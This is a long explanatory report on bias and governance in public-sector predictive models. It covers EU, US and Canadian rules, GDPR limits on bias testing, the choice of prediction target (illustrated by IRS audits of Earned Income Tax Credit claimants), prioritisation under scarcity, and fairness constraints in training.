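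The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for benefit decisions and the other uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Until the duties apply, there is no compliance with Article 10 to measure. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

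Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, set an earlier deadline for US federal agencies. They had until April 2026 to test "high-impact" AI systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The impact assessment must consider whether the data suits the purpose, but the memorandum, unlike Article 10, sets no standard for how representative the data must be. It also dropped its predecessor's separate duty to look for unfair effects on different groups.

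There is little evidence of compliance. The 2025 federal inventory covered the year before the deadline, so it cannot show whether agencies met the deadline. The memorandum does not bind state or city agencies such as ACS.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, even when a system only helps an official decide. Before launch, a department must test the data for unintended biases and confirm that it is relevant, accurate and up to date. It must also complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The higher levels require outside review and other safeguards. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems in line with the new requirements. The duty to test for bias is more direct than anything in the US memorandum, although departments choose the tests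 themselves.

### Testing for bias under privacy law

To find out whether a model wrongly flags more people of one ethnic origin, an agency needs to know people's ethnic origin. But Michael and Kostekoglou (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus*, explain that Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans processing data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other characteristics, with ten exceptions. An agency therefore needs an exception to test for differences by ethnicity or disability. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so the agency can test for differences between men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

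One exception covers processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest and has a basis in law. The AI Act originally supplied such a basis only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment of July 2026 moved the permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to providers of systems that are not high-risk. The preamble gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, where bias could exclude some groups from a service. According to the preamble, the permission should apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare. An agency that bought its model can therefore test it for ethnic bias without waiting until December 2027.

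The agency may use sensitive data only if it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, and record why it was needed. The agency may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. In January 2026, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about this use of sensitive data, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

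Because of the ban on passing data to other parties, an agency cannot send the supplier a list of applicants and their ethnic origins and ask for error rates. It is less clear whether a contractor who works only on the agency's instructions counts as another party. The safer arrangement is for the supplier to provide a score for each person and for the agency to match the scores with ethnicity on its own computers. The duty to delete data also complicates monitoring, because an agency that wants to repeat the test two years later may have to collect the data again and provide a new justification.

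Article 4a also doesn't give agencies data they lack. Many European agencies do not record ethnicity, and if they ask people to volunteer it, those who answer may differ from those who refuse. The amendment removes a legal obstacle for agencies that want to look for bias, but it doesn't oblige a deployer to test anything.

### What suppliers and registers reveal

An agency that buys a model may learn little about the training data from the supplier. Kuehnert and colleagues analyzed 39 supplier questionnaires, each with 23 open-ended questions, and found little on training data in most of them. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed. The team also investigated why suppliers disclosed so little and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public bodies.

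Suppliers did best at describing their product's purpose, for which 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 10 got the middle mark, usually because they named a type of data, such as project files from municipal permit departments, but not the municipalities. On performance, 18 mentioned a measure but gave no number.

The interviews suggest that officials and suppliers want different things from the form. Officials hoped to use it to judge quality and risk. Suppliers, who knew that the coalition of governments behind the form would publish the answers, often treated it as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The coalition mainly checks the forms for completeness, not accuracy. A poor form doesn't prove that the data is poor, and some officials found that suppliers became more open once they trusted the agency. But an agency can use a form like this only as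 a starting point for discussing the data with the supplier.

Public registers of algorithms have similar gaps. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, turned a proposal for a German national register into a checklist and used it to audit two German platforms from outside. They found gaps in several areas, particularly training data and risk assessments. The comparison is a little harsh, because neither platform was meant to be a comprehensive register.

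Peljto and colleagues also reviewed other registers. The Dutch national standard has one free-text field for data and does not separate training data from the data a system processes in use. A standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, has a required field for training data and an optional one for bias, but cities join voluntarily. Peljto and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study, which found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. The study also found that filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was.

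New York's register covers training data better than most. For 2025 the city asked agencies for more detail about their tools' training data, and outsiders could not have spotted the possible mismatch between the ACS model's training cases and the families it now scores without those answers. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before.

The list is probably incomplete. The state comptroller's 2026 follow-up audit found that the city still had no full inventory of its AI and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Agencies' risk assessments were often voluntary. A new law required the city to set up an office by June 2026 to analyse these tools and handle complaints. By August, the city had budgeted for six posts in the office but had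 announced nothing more about its work.

### What to put in the contract

A purchasing agency therefore has to get the missing information, and the right to check it, through the contract. Canada's directive is a useful model. It requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary software, and to let outsiders review it, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. If an agency cannot see a supplier's code or data, the US memorandum suggests sending the system test cases and studying the results. This can reveal uneven error rates, but not whether they come from the labels, the choice of training cases or something else.

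The contract should cover at least these items:

| What the agency obtains | What it can then check |
|---|---|
| The organisations, places and years the training cases came from, and how the supplier selected them | Whether the cases resemble the people the agency serves |
| Which cases someone investigated and why, and how the supplier labelled the rest | Whether the model learned from selective labels |
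| The exact definition of the label, and who decided it in each case | Whether the label records an event or an official's opinion |
| Test results for years after the training period, with nobody in both sets | Whether the model works on new cases |
| The right to run the model on the agency's own records and keep every score | Error rates by group, without handing over sensitive data |
| Notice and fresh test results before each retraining | Whether the model is learning from its own earlier choices |

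EU law will strengthen some agencies' position once the high-risk duties apply. An agency that builds a high-risk system around a model it bought becomes the system's provider, and its supplier must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. If an agency turns an ordinary tool into a high-risk one, the original provider generally has to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not become a high-risk system. Suppliers have a reason to put that exclusion in their terms, so the agency should check for it before signing.

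No supplier can provide the outcomes of cases that nobody investigated, so the agency has to investigate a random sample itself. If the office in the two-district example used a tenth of its 600 investigations for randomly chosen applications, it would find about six errors a year, too few to compare the districts. After five years it would have about 30, enough to detect a large difference between the districts but not a small one. An office that wants an answer sooner has to use more of its investigations for random checks, which leaves fewer for its best leads.

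## What should the system be trained to predict?

Even with perfectly accurate labels, a model can be trained to predict the wrong thing. A statute might require an agency to help people in need, keep children safe or collect the tax that people owe. No database records any of these directly, so the agency picks a target it can count, such as overpaid benefits or children taken into care. The best evidence on how much this choice matters comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because researchers could compare two targets on the same tax returns.

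### Who gets audited

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the income of low- and middle-income workers in the United States. The amount depends on earnings and children, and the rules on which adult may claim a child are complicated. Officials estimate that improper payments make up around a quarter of the total. About 19% of taxpayers claimed the credit for 2014, but EITC returns have accounted for 40% or more of individual audits in recent years. This emphasis dates from a 1997 deal in which Congress kept funding the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement.

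In 2014, a program called the Dependent Database picked about three-quarters of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns that the IRS audited, with no human review at the selection step. Its stated purpose is to find people who claim refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, without qualifying for them. Its target is therefore overclaimed credits, which are only part of the tax that people fail to pay.

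Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. They also had the results of 71,878 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Most agencies lack such results for people nobody suspected.

The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name *F*, surname *S* and neighbourhood *G*, a census area of 600 to 3,000 people:

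$$P(B\mid F,S,G)=\frac{P(F\mid B)\,P(S\mid B)\,P(G\mid B)\,P(B)}{\sum_{r}P(F\mid r)\,P(S\mid r)\,P(G\mid r)\,P(r)}$$

Here *B* means that the taxpayer is Black, and the sum runs over Black and non-Black taxpayers. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which is probably false. Elzayn and colleagues therefore checked the probabilities against North Carolina voter records, which list race, and found them reasonably accurate.

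The researchers then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In the first, a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The second method measures how steeply audit rates rise with the estimated probability of being Black. It overstates the gap if, within each racial group, people with higher probabilities face more audits. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

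The first method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. Across both methods, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but that explains only part of the gap, because the ratio among claimants was still 2.9 to 4.4. Even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often.

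### Changing the target

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues trained two models on the EITC returns from the random audits, using largely the same facts that the IRS uses. One predicted overclaimed credits and the other predicted all underreported tax. For each model, they selected the returns with the highest predictions until they reached the actual audit rate for EITC claimants, about 1.45%. For comparison, they ranked the returns by the true amounts, as a perfect model would.

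| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

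The model that predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real disparity, while the one that predicted total underreporting reversed it. Under the second model, other claimants faced audits almost four times as often as Black claimants. Changing the target moved the gap by 3 percentage points, from 1.75 points in one direction to 1.26 in the other. If the IRS had kept the old target and predicted it perfectly, its actual gap of 1.96 points would have shrunk by only 0.88 points, to 1.08.

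This is good evidence that the target can matter more than accuracy. It doesn't prove that the target matters more than every correction, because an agency could use a constraint to bring the two audit rates together. But the IRS would still look mainly for mistakes about children and miss many of the largest debts.

Those debts belong mostly to people with businesses who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit. The gain from overclaiming a credit is limited (the maximum EITC in 2014 was $6,143), but the amount of income someone can hide is not. When the researchers ranked returns by true overclaimed credits, 80% of those selected had wrongly claimed a child and 27% had underreported business income. When they ranked by true total underreporting, 27% had wrongly claimed a child and 86% had underreported business income.

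Black claimants were more likely than others to claim a child wrongly (26.6% versus 16.3%) and less likely to hide very large amounts of business income. Family structure may explain some of the errors, because Black Americans have lower marriage rates and the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child they help support. Faulty data may add to the gap, because birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father, which makes valid claims harder to confirm.

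The new target would make audits more expensive. An EITC audit costs the IRS an average of $369.70 if the return has substantial business income and $23.09 if it doesn't. The share of audited returns with such income would rise from 3% to 93%, so the average cost would increase from about $33 to about $345. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. Based on the averages in the table, each audit would find about $4,200 more in tax.

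But that assumes the IRS can pay for the same number of audits. With a fixed budget, it could do only about a tenth as many under the new target, and would find roughly $29 for each dollar spent, compared with $178 under the old one. This calculation is rough and probably understates the return from the new target, because an agency doing fewer audits would choose only the largest suspected debts. Still, an agency that is short of staff has a financial reason to keep the old target.

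Another limit of the simulation is that the researchers had to build substitutes for the IRS's real selection models, which are confidential. They also did not consider how much each kind of audit deters other people from cheating, and this deterrence might justify some audits that recover little money.

### What the IRS has done since

In a September 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) said its own work had validated the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits and said it would test two new ways of selecting EITC returns and publish the results.

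The IRS division responsible for Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total hardly changed.

The study was probably not the only cause. In 2022 the Treasury had told the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000, and almost all of this division's audits concern such households. However, one of the two trials responds directly to the study. It uses machine learning to find EITC claimants with doubtful business expenses and audits them by post, which should keep the cost down. The other trial replaces the Dependent Database's rules with a machine learning model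 but still predicts whether people qualify for credits. The study suggests that predicting this old target more accurately is the less promising way to reduce the disparity.

By May 2025 the IRS had no results from either trial, and TIGTA found that it had set no goal for reducing the disparity. Officials said they wanted people with similar levels of noncompliance to face a similar risk of audit. Whether the IRS meets that standard depends on whether "noncompliance" means overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax, which is the original question of what the system should predict. The IRS did agree to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

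An agency can also reintroduce an unwanted target through the measure it uses to judge success. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the IRS relies heavily on the "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. If someone never answers the IRS's letters, the IRS usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as a success. IRS researchers found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it may select people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. GAO recommended calculating the rate without these cases. The IRS agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open as of early 2025.

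The IRS has since lost much of its capacity for difficult audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that it had 17,517 people working on audits and collections by January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal year 2024. Audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal year 2025. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the extra tax the IRS proposed after field audits, which involve meeting the taxpayer, dropped from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount from postal audits rose in 2025. The postal figures cover all taxpayers, not only EITC claimants. But most of the racial disparity in 2014 came from postal audits, so moving back towards them could undo some of the change.

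### Counting years of life

Sometimes an agency chooses the right kind of outcome but measures it over the wrong period. Since 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donated organs in the UK, has ranked many adult liver patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, but it counts only the next five years.

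Suppose doctors knew that a 30-year-old would live for 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 60-year-old would live for 1.5 years without and 15 with. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 13.5. Over the first five years, though, the younger patient gains only 2 years (5 minus 3) and the older one gains 3.5 (5 minus 1.5), so the older patient gets the liver. Younger patients often survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their score, and the score excludes the decades they might gain after the first five years.

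One reason for a short period is that predictions for the next five years are more reliable than predictions for the next thirty. Another is that a patient who will die soon has an urgent claim. But a short period favours the old as clearly as a longer one would favour the young. Medical data can show how long people are likely to live, but not how to weigh an older patient's next three years against a younger patient's next thirty.

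### Predicting what the agency will do

The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps staff decide whether to investigate when someone reports a family. Its purpose is to protect children from harm, but it predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

The removal of a child from home is easy to count, and it usually follows a serious official judgement. But it is also the authorities' own action, and partly a response to their own suspicions. If officials remove children from poor families more readily than from rich ones in similar circumstances, the model will give poor families higher scores, and those scores will correctly predict what officials do. A high score can also lead to an investigation, which makes officials more likely to find grounds for removal.

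The tool's developers later compared its scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores had received treatment for injuries more often. This suggests that removal carries some information about harm. The comparison doesn't show whether two families with equally safe homes get equal scores. Hospital records would also make a poor target, since they miss most neglect and include many accidents.

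New York's child-protection model has a similar weakness, because it predicts which allegations caseworkers will find substantiated. In both places, accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with what the agency itself later did. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the agency was right to act.

### Ranking people when there isn't enough

Agencies use most of these systems to rank people, and only those near the top receive a liver, a visit or an audit. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse what happens to different groups as the supply shrinks. They divide people into categories, with *n<sub>i</sub>* people in category *i*, and suppose an agency has *B* places in a programme.

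Under strict priority, the agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. If the places run out partway through a category, everyone in it has the same chance. A person in category *i* gets a place with probability

$$P_i=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{B-\sum_{j<i}n_j}{n_i}\right)\right)$$

where the sum counts everyone in higher categories. Under weighted shares, each category receives a fixed part of the supply in proportion to its weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability is

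$$P_i=\min\left(1,\ \frac{w_i\,B}{n_i\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

For example, suppose that 500 people from each of two groups apply for housing.

| Assessed need | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 |
| Medium | 150 | 150 |
| Low | 260 | 340 |

With 400 homes and strict priority, everyone with high or medium need gets one. This gives homes to 48% of group A and 32% of group B, so members of A are 1.5 times as likely to get one. With 100 homes, the figures are 18% and 2%, so members of A are nine times as likely to get one. The difference is 16 percentage points in both cases, so an official who looks only at the difference would see no change.

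If the agency instead gave 50% of the homes to the high category, 30% to the medium and 20% to the low, members of A would be about 2.2 times as likely to get one. The ratio would be the same with 50 homes as with 100, because each category would get half as many.

Moon and Guha conclude that relative gaps under strict priority can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarce. That is true, but how large they become depends on who is in the top category. In the housing example, the ratio stops rising at nine, because once only people with high need get homes, further cuts reduce both groups' chances by the same proportion. If the top category had 99 people from group A and one from group B instead of ten, the ratio would reach 99. If it had nobody from group B, that group's members would have no chance of a home and the ratio would be infinite.

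A trained model usually gives each person an individual score, so an agency with fewer places can raise its threshold and select a smaller number of people with more extreme scores. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. At a threshold that selects half of the lower-scoring group, members of the higher-scoring group are 1.4 times as likely to be selected. The ratio is 2.9 when the threshold selects 2.3% of the lower-scoring group and 4.6 when it selects 0.13%, and it keeps rising without limit as the threshold increases.

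The tax data contain the same pattern. Non-Black EITC claimants were 1.9 times as likely as Black claimants to be among the top 10% of people who underreported business income, 2.5 times as likely to be in the top 5% and about 4 times as likely to be in the top 1%. The IRS audits fewer than 2% of EITC claimants, so even a modest difference between groups in the outcome it chooses to predict can lead to a large difference in who gets audited.

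Moon and Guha also applied the two rules to shelter data from a large North American city, giving families priority over single adults. If the city could house 5% of the people in its shelters, strict priority would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others, a relative gap of about 26%. With weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, the gap would be 13%. These gaps are much smaller than in the invented example because the groups' shares of families and single adults differed less.

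With 50 homes in the earlier example, weighted shares would give ten to people with low need while 75 people with high need went without. That is hard to defend if the assessment measures need well. If it measures need poorly, however, strict priority gives every available home to the people it rates highest, while weighted shares limit the harm by giving some homes to others. An agency should therefore be confident in its target before it adopts strict priority, especially when it can help only a few people.

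### Overseeing the choice

An agency can start by keeping a written record of the targets it considered and rejected. For each one, the record should state what the target counts, whom it would select, what acting on it would cost and why the agency rejected it. The comparison of tax targets above is close to such a record, although outsiders produced it years after the IRS chose its target. They could make the comparison only because the IRS audits some people at random. An agency without random checks could list its alternatives but say little about their effects.

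In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a more formal version, the Reward Report. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, but they also want authorities to use it for other kinds of AI. In a Reward Report, designers state which measures they considered, what feedback the system receives and why they thought the specification appropriate. They also state when they will revise the report in light of how the system performs. Gilbert and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit these choices and challenge them in court.

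A report of this kind does not have to help people cheat. The IRS keeps the facts that raise a taxpayer's score secret, but it has disclosed that the Dependent Database looks for overclaimed credits. It could publish its reasons for preferring that target and promise to reconsider it if, for example, more than a certain share of its successful audits came from people who never replied.

There is little evidence that documents alone change decisions. The Dutch register entries mentioned earlier made civil servants stop and think, but that is much less than changing the prediction target. The IRS did change its approach after researchers measured the effects of its choice, published the results and drew Congress's attention. Even then, the clearest change was in the number of audits, and TIGTA had no evidence yet that the racial disparity had fallen.

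People affected by a system can also help choose its target. They don't need to understand the model to have a view on whether five years is too short a period, or whether removal from home is a fair stand-in for harm. They may also notice different things. Moon and Guha point out that a planner may be satisfied with a small difference in percentage points, while someone waiting for a home may care more that another group's chances are several times better.

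Kidney allocation in the United States suggests that public participation can change a system's target. In 2007 the national transplant network presented a plan to rank patients largely by the years of life they would gain, which would have favoured younger patients. Older patients and others objected, and the network dropped the plan after years of public debate. The system that began in 2014 makes more limited use of expected survival, mainly to match the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest with the fifth of patients likely to live longest. David Robinson describes this history in *Voices in the Code* (2022).

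Kidney patients had unusual advantages, though. They knew they were on a waiting list, they had doctors and patient groups to speak for them, and the network had to consult the public. Someone who claims a tax credit or is reported to a child-protection agency may not know that a model has scored their case. An agency that wants their views would have to seek out these people, for example by inviting those who have been through an audit or investigation, including those it wrongly suspected.

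## How is a norm written into training as a constraint?

An agency can choose a sensible target and still find that the model's mistakes fall mainly on one group. The benefit office's model in the first example wrongly flagged 15% of group B but only 7.5% of group A. If officials decide that this gap is too wide, they can have developers set a limit on it during training. The training algorithm then searches for the most accurate model within that limit. This is called constrained optimisation.

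### The price of a norm

Let *R*(*f*) be the average loss of a model *f*, and let *F<sub>A</sub>* and *F<sub>B</sub>* be its false positive shares in the two groups. Officials set a tolerance ε, the widest gap they will accept:

$$\min_f R(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |F_B(f)-F_A(f)|\le\varepsilon$$

Training software usually minimises a single number, so developers fold the condition into the objective function. The result is the Lagrangian:

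$$L(f,\lambda)=R(f)+\lambda\,\big(|F_B(f)-F_A(f)|-\varepsilon\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. One procedure adjusts the model to make *L* small, while another adjusts λ to make *L* large. While the gap exceeds the tolerance, λ rises, so narrowing the gap lowers *L* by more. If the gap is well within the tolerance, λ falls to zero and the norm adds no penalty. Once the two procedures settle, λ measures how fast the lowest achievable loss rises as officials tighten the tolerance.

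The benefit office shows how this works. Suppose it has enough staff for 160 investigations, and its model sorts the 1,000 applicants into these bands:

| Risk of an error | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 people at 40% | 60 people at 50% |
| Middle | 100 people at 20% | 40 people at 15% |
| Lowest | 600 people at 3.3% | 100 people at 4% |

With no constraint, the office investigates the highest band in each group and finds 40 + 30 = 70 errors. Suppose officials require equal false positive shares. The office can comply while missing the fewest errors by moving investigations from B's highest band to A's middle band. Each switch finds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 fewer errors on average. It lowers B's false positive share by 0.25 percentage points (half a wrong flag among 200 people) and raises A's by 0.1 points (0.8 of a wrong flag among 800). The gap therefore closes by 0.35 points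 per switch, and the office misses 0.3 / 0.35, or about 0.86, more errors for each point closed. Closing the whole gap of 7.5 points takes about 21 switches.

| | No constraint | Equal false positive shares |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated in A | 100 | 121.4 |
| People investigated in B | 60 | 38.6 |
| Errors found | 70 | 63.6 |
| People wrongly investigated | 90 | 96.4 |
| False positive share in A | 7.5% | 9.6% |
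| False positive share in B | 15% | 9.6% |
| False discovery rate in A | 60% | 63.5% |
| False discovery rate in B | 50% | 50% |

(The fractions are averages. In practice the office would draw lots to investigate about 39 of the 60 people in B's highest band and 21 of the 100 in A's middle band.)

About 11 fewer people in B face a wrongful investigation, but about 17 more in A do. The gap in false discovery rates grows from 10 points to 13.5, so by that measure the constraint makes the system less fair.

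The constraint also changes how the office treats individuals. At a weight of 0.86 errors per point, a wrong flag in B counts as 0.43 errors because it widens the gap by half a point. A wrong flag in A subtracts 0.11 errors because it narrows the gap. Investigating someone in B with a 50% risk then has a value of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.29, the same as investigating someone in A with a 20% risk (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.11). Between an applicant from A and one from B, each with a 30% risk, the office would investigate only the one from A. This calculation does not show whether equality law permits that difference in treatment.

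Officials don't have to close the whole gap. A tolerance of two points would add 4.7 errors instead of 6.4. Here, each point closed adds the same number of errors because every switch is between the same two bands. With real scores, each further point usually adds more errors than the last, since the office starts with the switches that add the fewest.

The office should expect the optimiser to produce the largest gap the constraint allows. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, point out that linear optimisation problems have a best solution on the boundary of what the constraints allow, although other problems may have theirs inside it. The benefit office's problem is linear, so a tolerance of two points would produce a gap of two points. Officials should therefore choose a tolerance that they would accept as the actual gap.

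### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting is one of the simplest ways to pursue such a norm, because it leaves the training program alone and changes only how much each past case counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed it for records of past decisions that were themselves biased, such as an employment bureau's files on whom companies had hired. Each case from group *s* with label *y* gets the weight

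$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

A case's weight is how common its combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common that combination is in the data. In the benefit office's records, 12% of all applications have errors. Applications with errors get a weight of 1.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B, while those without errors get 0.98 in A and 1.1 in B. After weighting, both groups have an error rate of 12%.

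The method guarantees that equality only in the weighted training data, not in the trained model's results, and it aims at equal shares flagged rather than equal false positive shares. Suppose the benefit office's model takes group membership into account and estimates the weighted probabilities correctly. The score of A's highest band would rise from 40% to 45%, and the score of B's highest band would fall from 50% to 35%. The office would still investigate the same 160 people, because both bands would still rank above the next one, A's middle band at 23%. If the office had used a fixed threshold of 38% instead, the model would stop flagging anyone in B and miss all 40 of that group's errors.

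Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied which groups reweighting makes worse off. They generated 3,000 datasets for each of several combinations of group size and base rate, with labels that were correct by design. In one combination, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting cut the gap between the shares of each group flagged from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1. But the model missed 36.8% of the minority's true cases, up from 30.7%. About three-quarters of the apparent progress towards equal miss rates came from worse results for the minority rather than better results for the majority.

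This happens because reweighting pulls each group's scores towards the base rate of the whole population. A large group mostly determines that rate, so a small group's scores have further to move. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so an agency that checked only accuracy would have missed the effect. With a decision tree, the two groups' miss rates were almost equal before reweighting and 4.3 points apart afterwards.

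Whether this is harmful depends on the labels and on the purpose of the flag. Ionescu and colleagues were thinking of health care, where a missed case means someone goes without treatment. If investigators had looked harder for errors in group B, its recorded base rate would be too high, and lowering its scores could correct the mistake. (Amsterdam reweighted the training data for its welfare model partly for this reason.) But the formula makes the same adjustment whether the difference between the groups is real or results from past suspicion.

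Reweighting may also not have the intended effect when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, according to *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022). Such a model can fit every training case almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any penalty for the weights to multiply. Discarding some of the majority's cases at random works better for these models.

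### A penalty in the loss

Developers often add the gap to the loss with a fixed weight *c*, and train the model to minimise the sum:

$$R(f)+c\,\big(F_B(f)-F_A(f)\big)$$

This looks like the Lagrangian, but the tolerance has disappeared, and *c* stays where the developer put it.

The benefit office would find it hard to choose *c*. Suppose it ranks applicants by errors found, minus *c* for each point by which B's false positive share exceeds A's. If *c* is 0.85, the office investigates the same 160 people as before and the gap remains 7.5 points. If *c* is 0.86, it investigates nobody in B, and A's false positive share rises to 13.5%. No weight gives a result in between except exactly 6/7, at which every mixture of the two scores equally well. Penalising a gap in either direction would solve this particular problem, since any weight above 0.86 would then close the gap exactly.

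Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the difficulty is more general. For some problems, no fixed weight leads to the best model that meets the requirement. They also tested 20 weights on a task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. The weights spanned six orders of magnitude, but none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the weight adjust during training, using the rule

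$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,(\text{current value}-\text{limit})\big)$$

where η sets how quickly the multiplier reacts. This hit the target for 15 of 20 values of η, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. It added about 5% to the training time. A finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, as they acknowledge, but each attempt requires another full training run.

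Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters more for public agencies. A constraint sets a level, such as two percentage points, which an official can approve and an auditor can check. Loosening it is a visible change of policy. A developer who lowers the penalty weight *c* from 5 to 3 also loosens the norm, but the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is better when an agency wants to discourage something but has no clear limit in mind. They also concede that methods with an adjustable multiplier can oscillate, and that a model may meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new cases.

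### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned the contest between model and multiplier into an algorithm that works with almost any training program. The benefit office would use it as follows:

1. Developers write the norm as limits on averages. For the false positive share, one limit says that B's share may not be much higher than A's, and another says the reverse. Each limit has its own multiplier.
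2. The algorithm converts the multipliers into costs for each training case. If B's false positive share is too high, wrong flags in B become more expensive and wrong flags in A become cheaper.
3. An ordinary training program finds the model with the lowest total cost. The program needs no information about the norm.
4. The algorithm measures the gap that this model produces. It raises the multiplier of any limit that the model breaks and lowers the others.
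5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps every model. It stops when neither the average of the models nor the average of the multipliers could be improved by more than a small margin, which the developers choose.

The result is a lottery in which the system draws one of the saved models at random for each new application and uses its answer. A single model would have to treat everyone in B's highest band alike if their recorded facts were the same. The lottery lets the system investigate 64% of them, the proportion needed to equalize false positive shares.

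An agency that does not want to tell a court that it decides by lottery could use another version from Agarwal and colleagues, which tries many values of the multipliers and returns a single model. Its results on test data were very close to the lottery's, but it needs too many trials to be practical with four or more groups.

On the training data, the algorithm can get as close as the developers want to the lowest error possible within the limits, given enough repetitions. On new cases from the same population, the guarantee includes an extra margin for chance. For most types of model, this margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases in the group. Group B has a quarter as many applications as group A, so its margin is twice as wide. Small groups therefore get the weakest guarantee, although they often need protection most.

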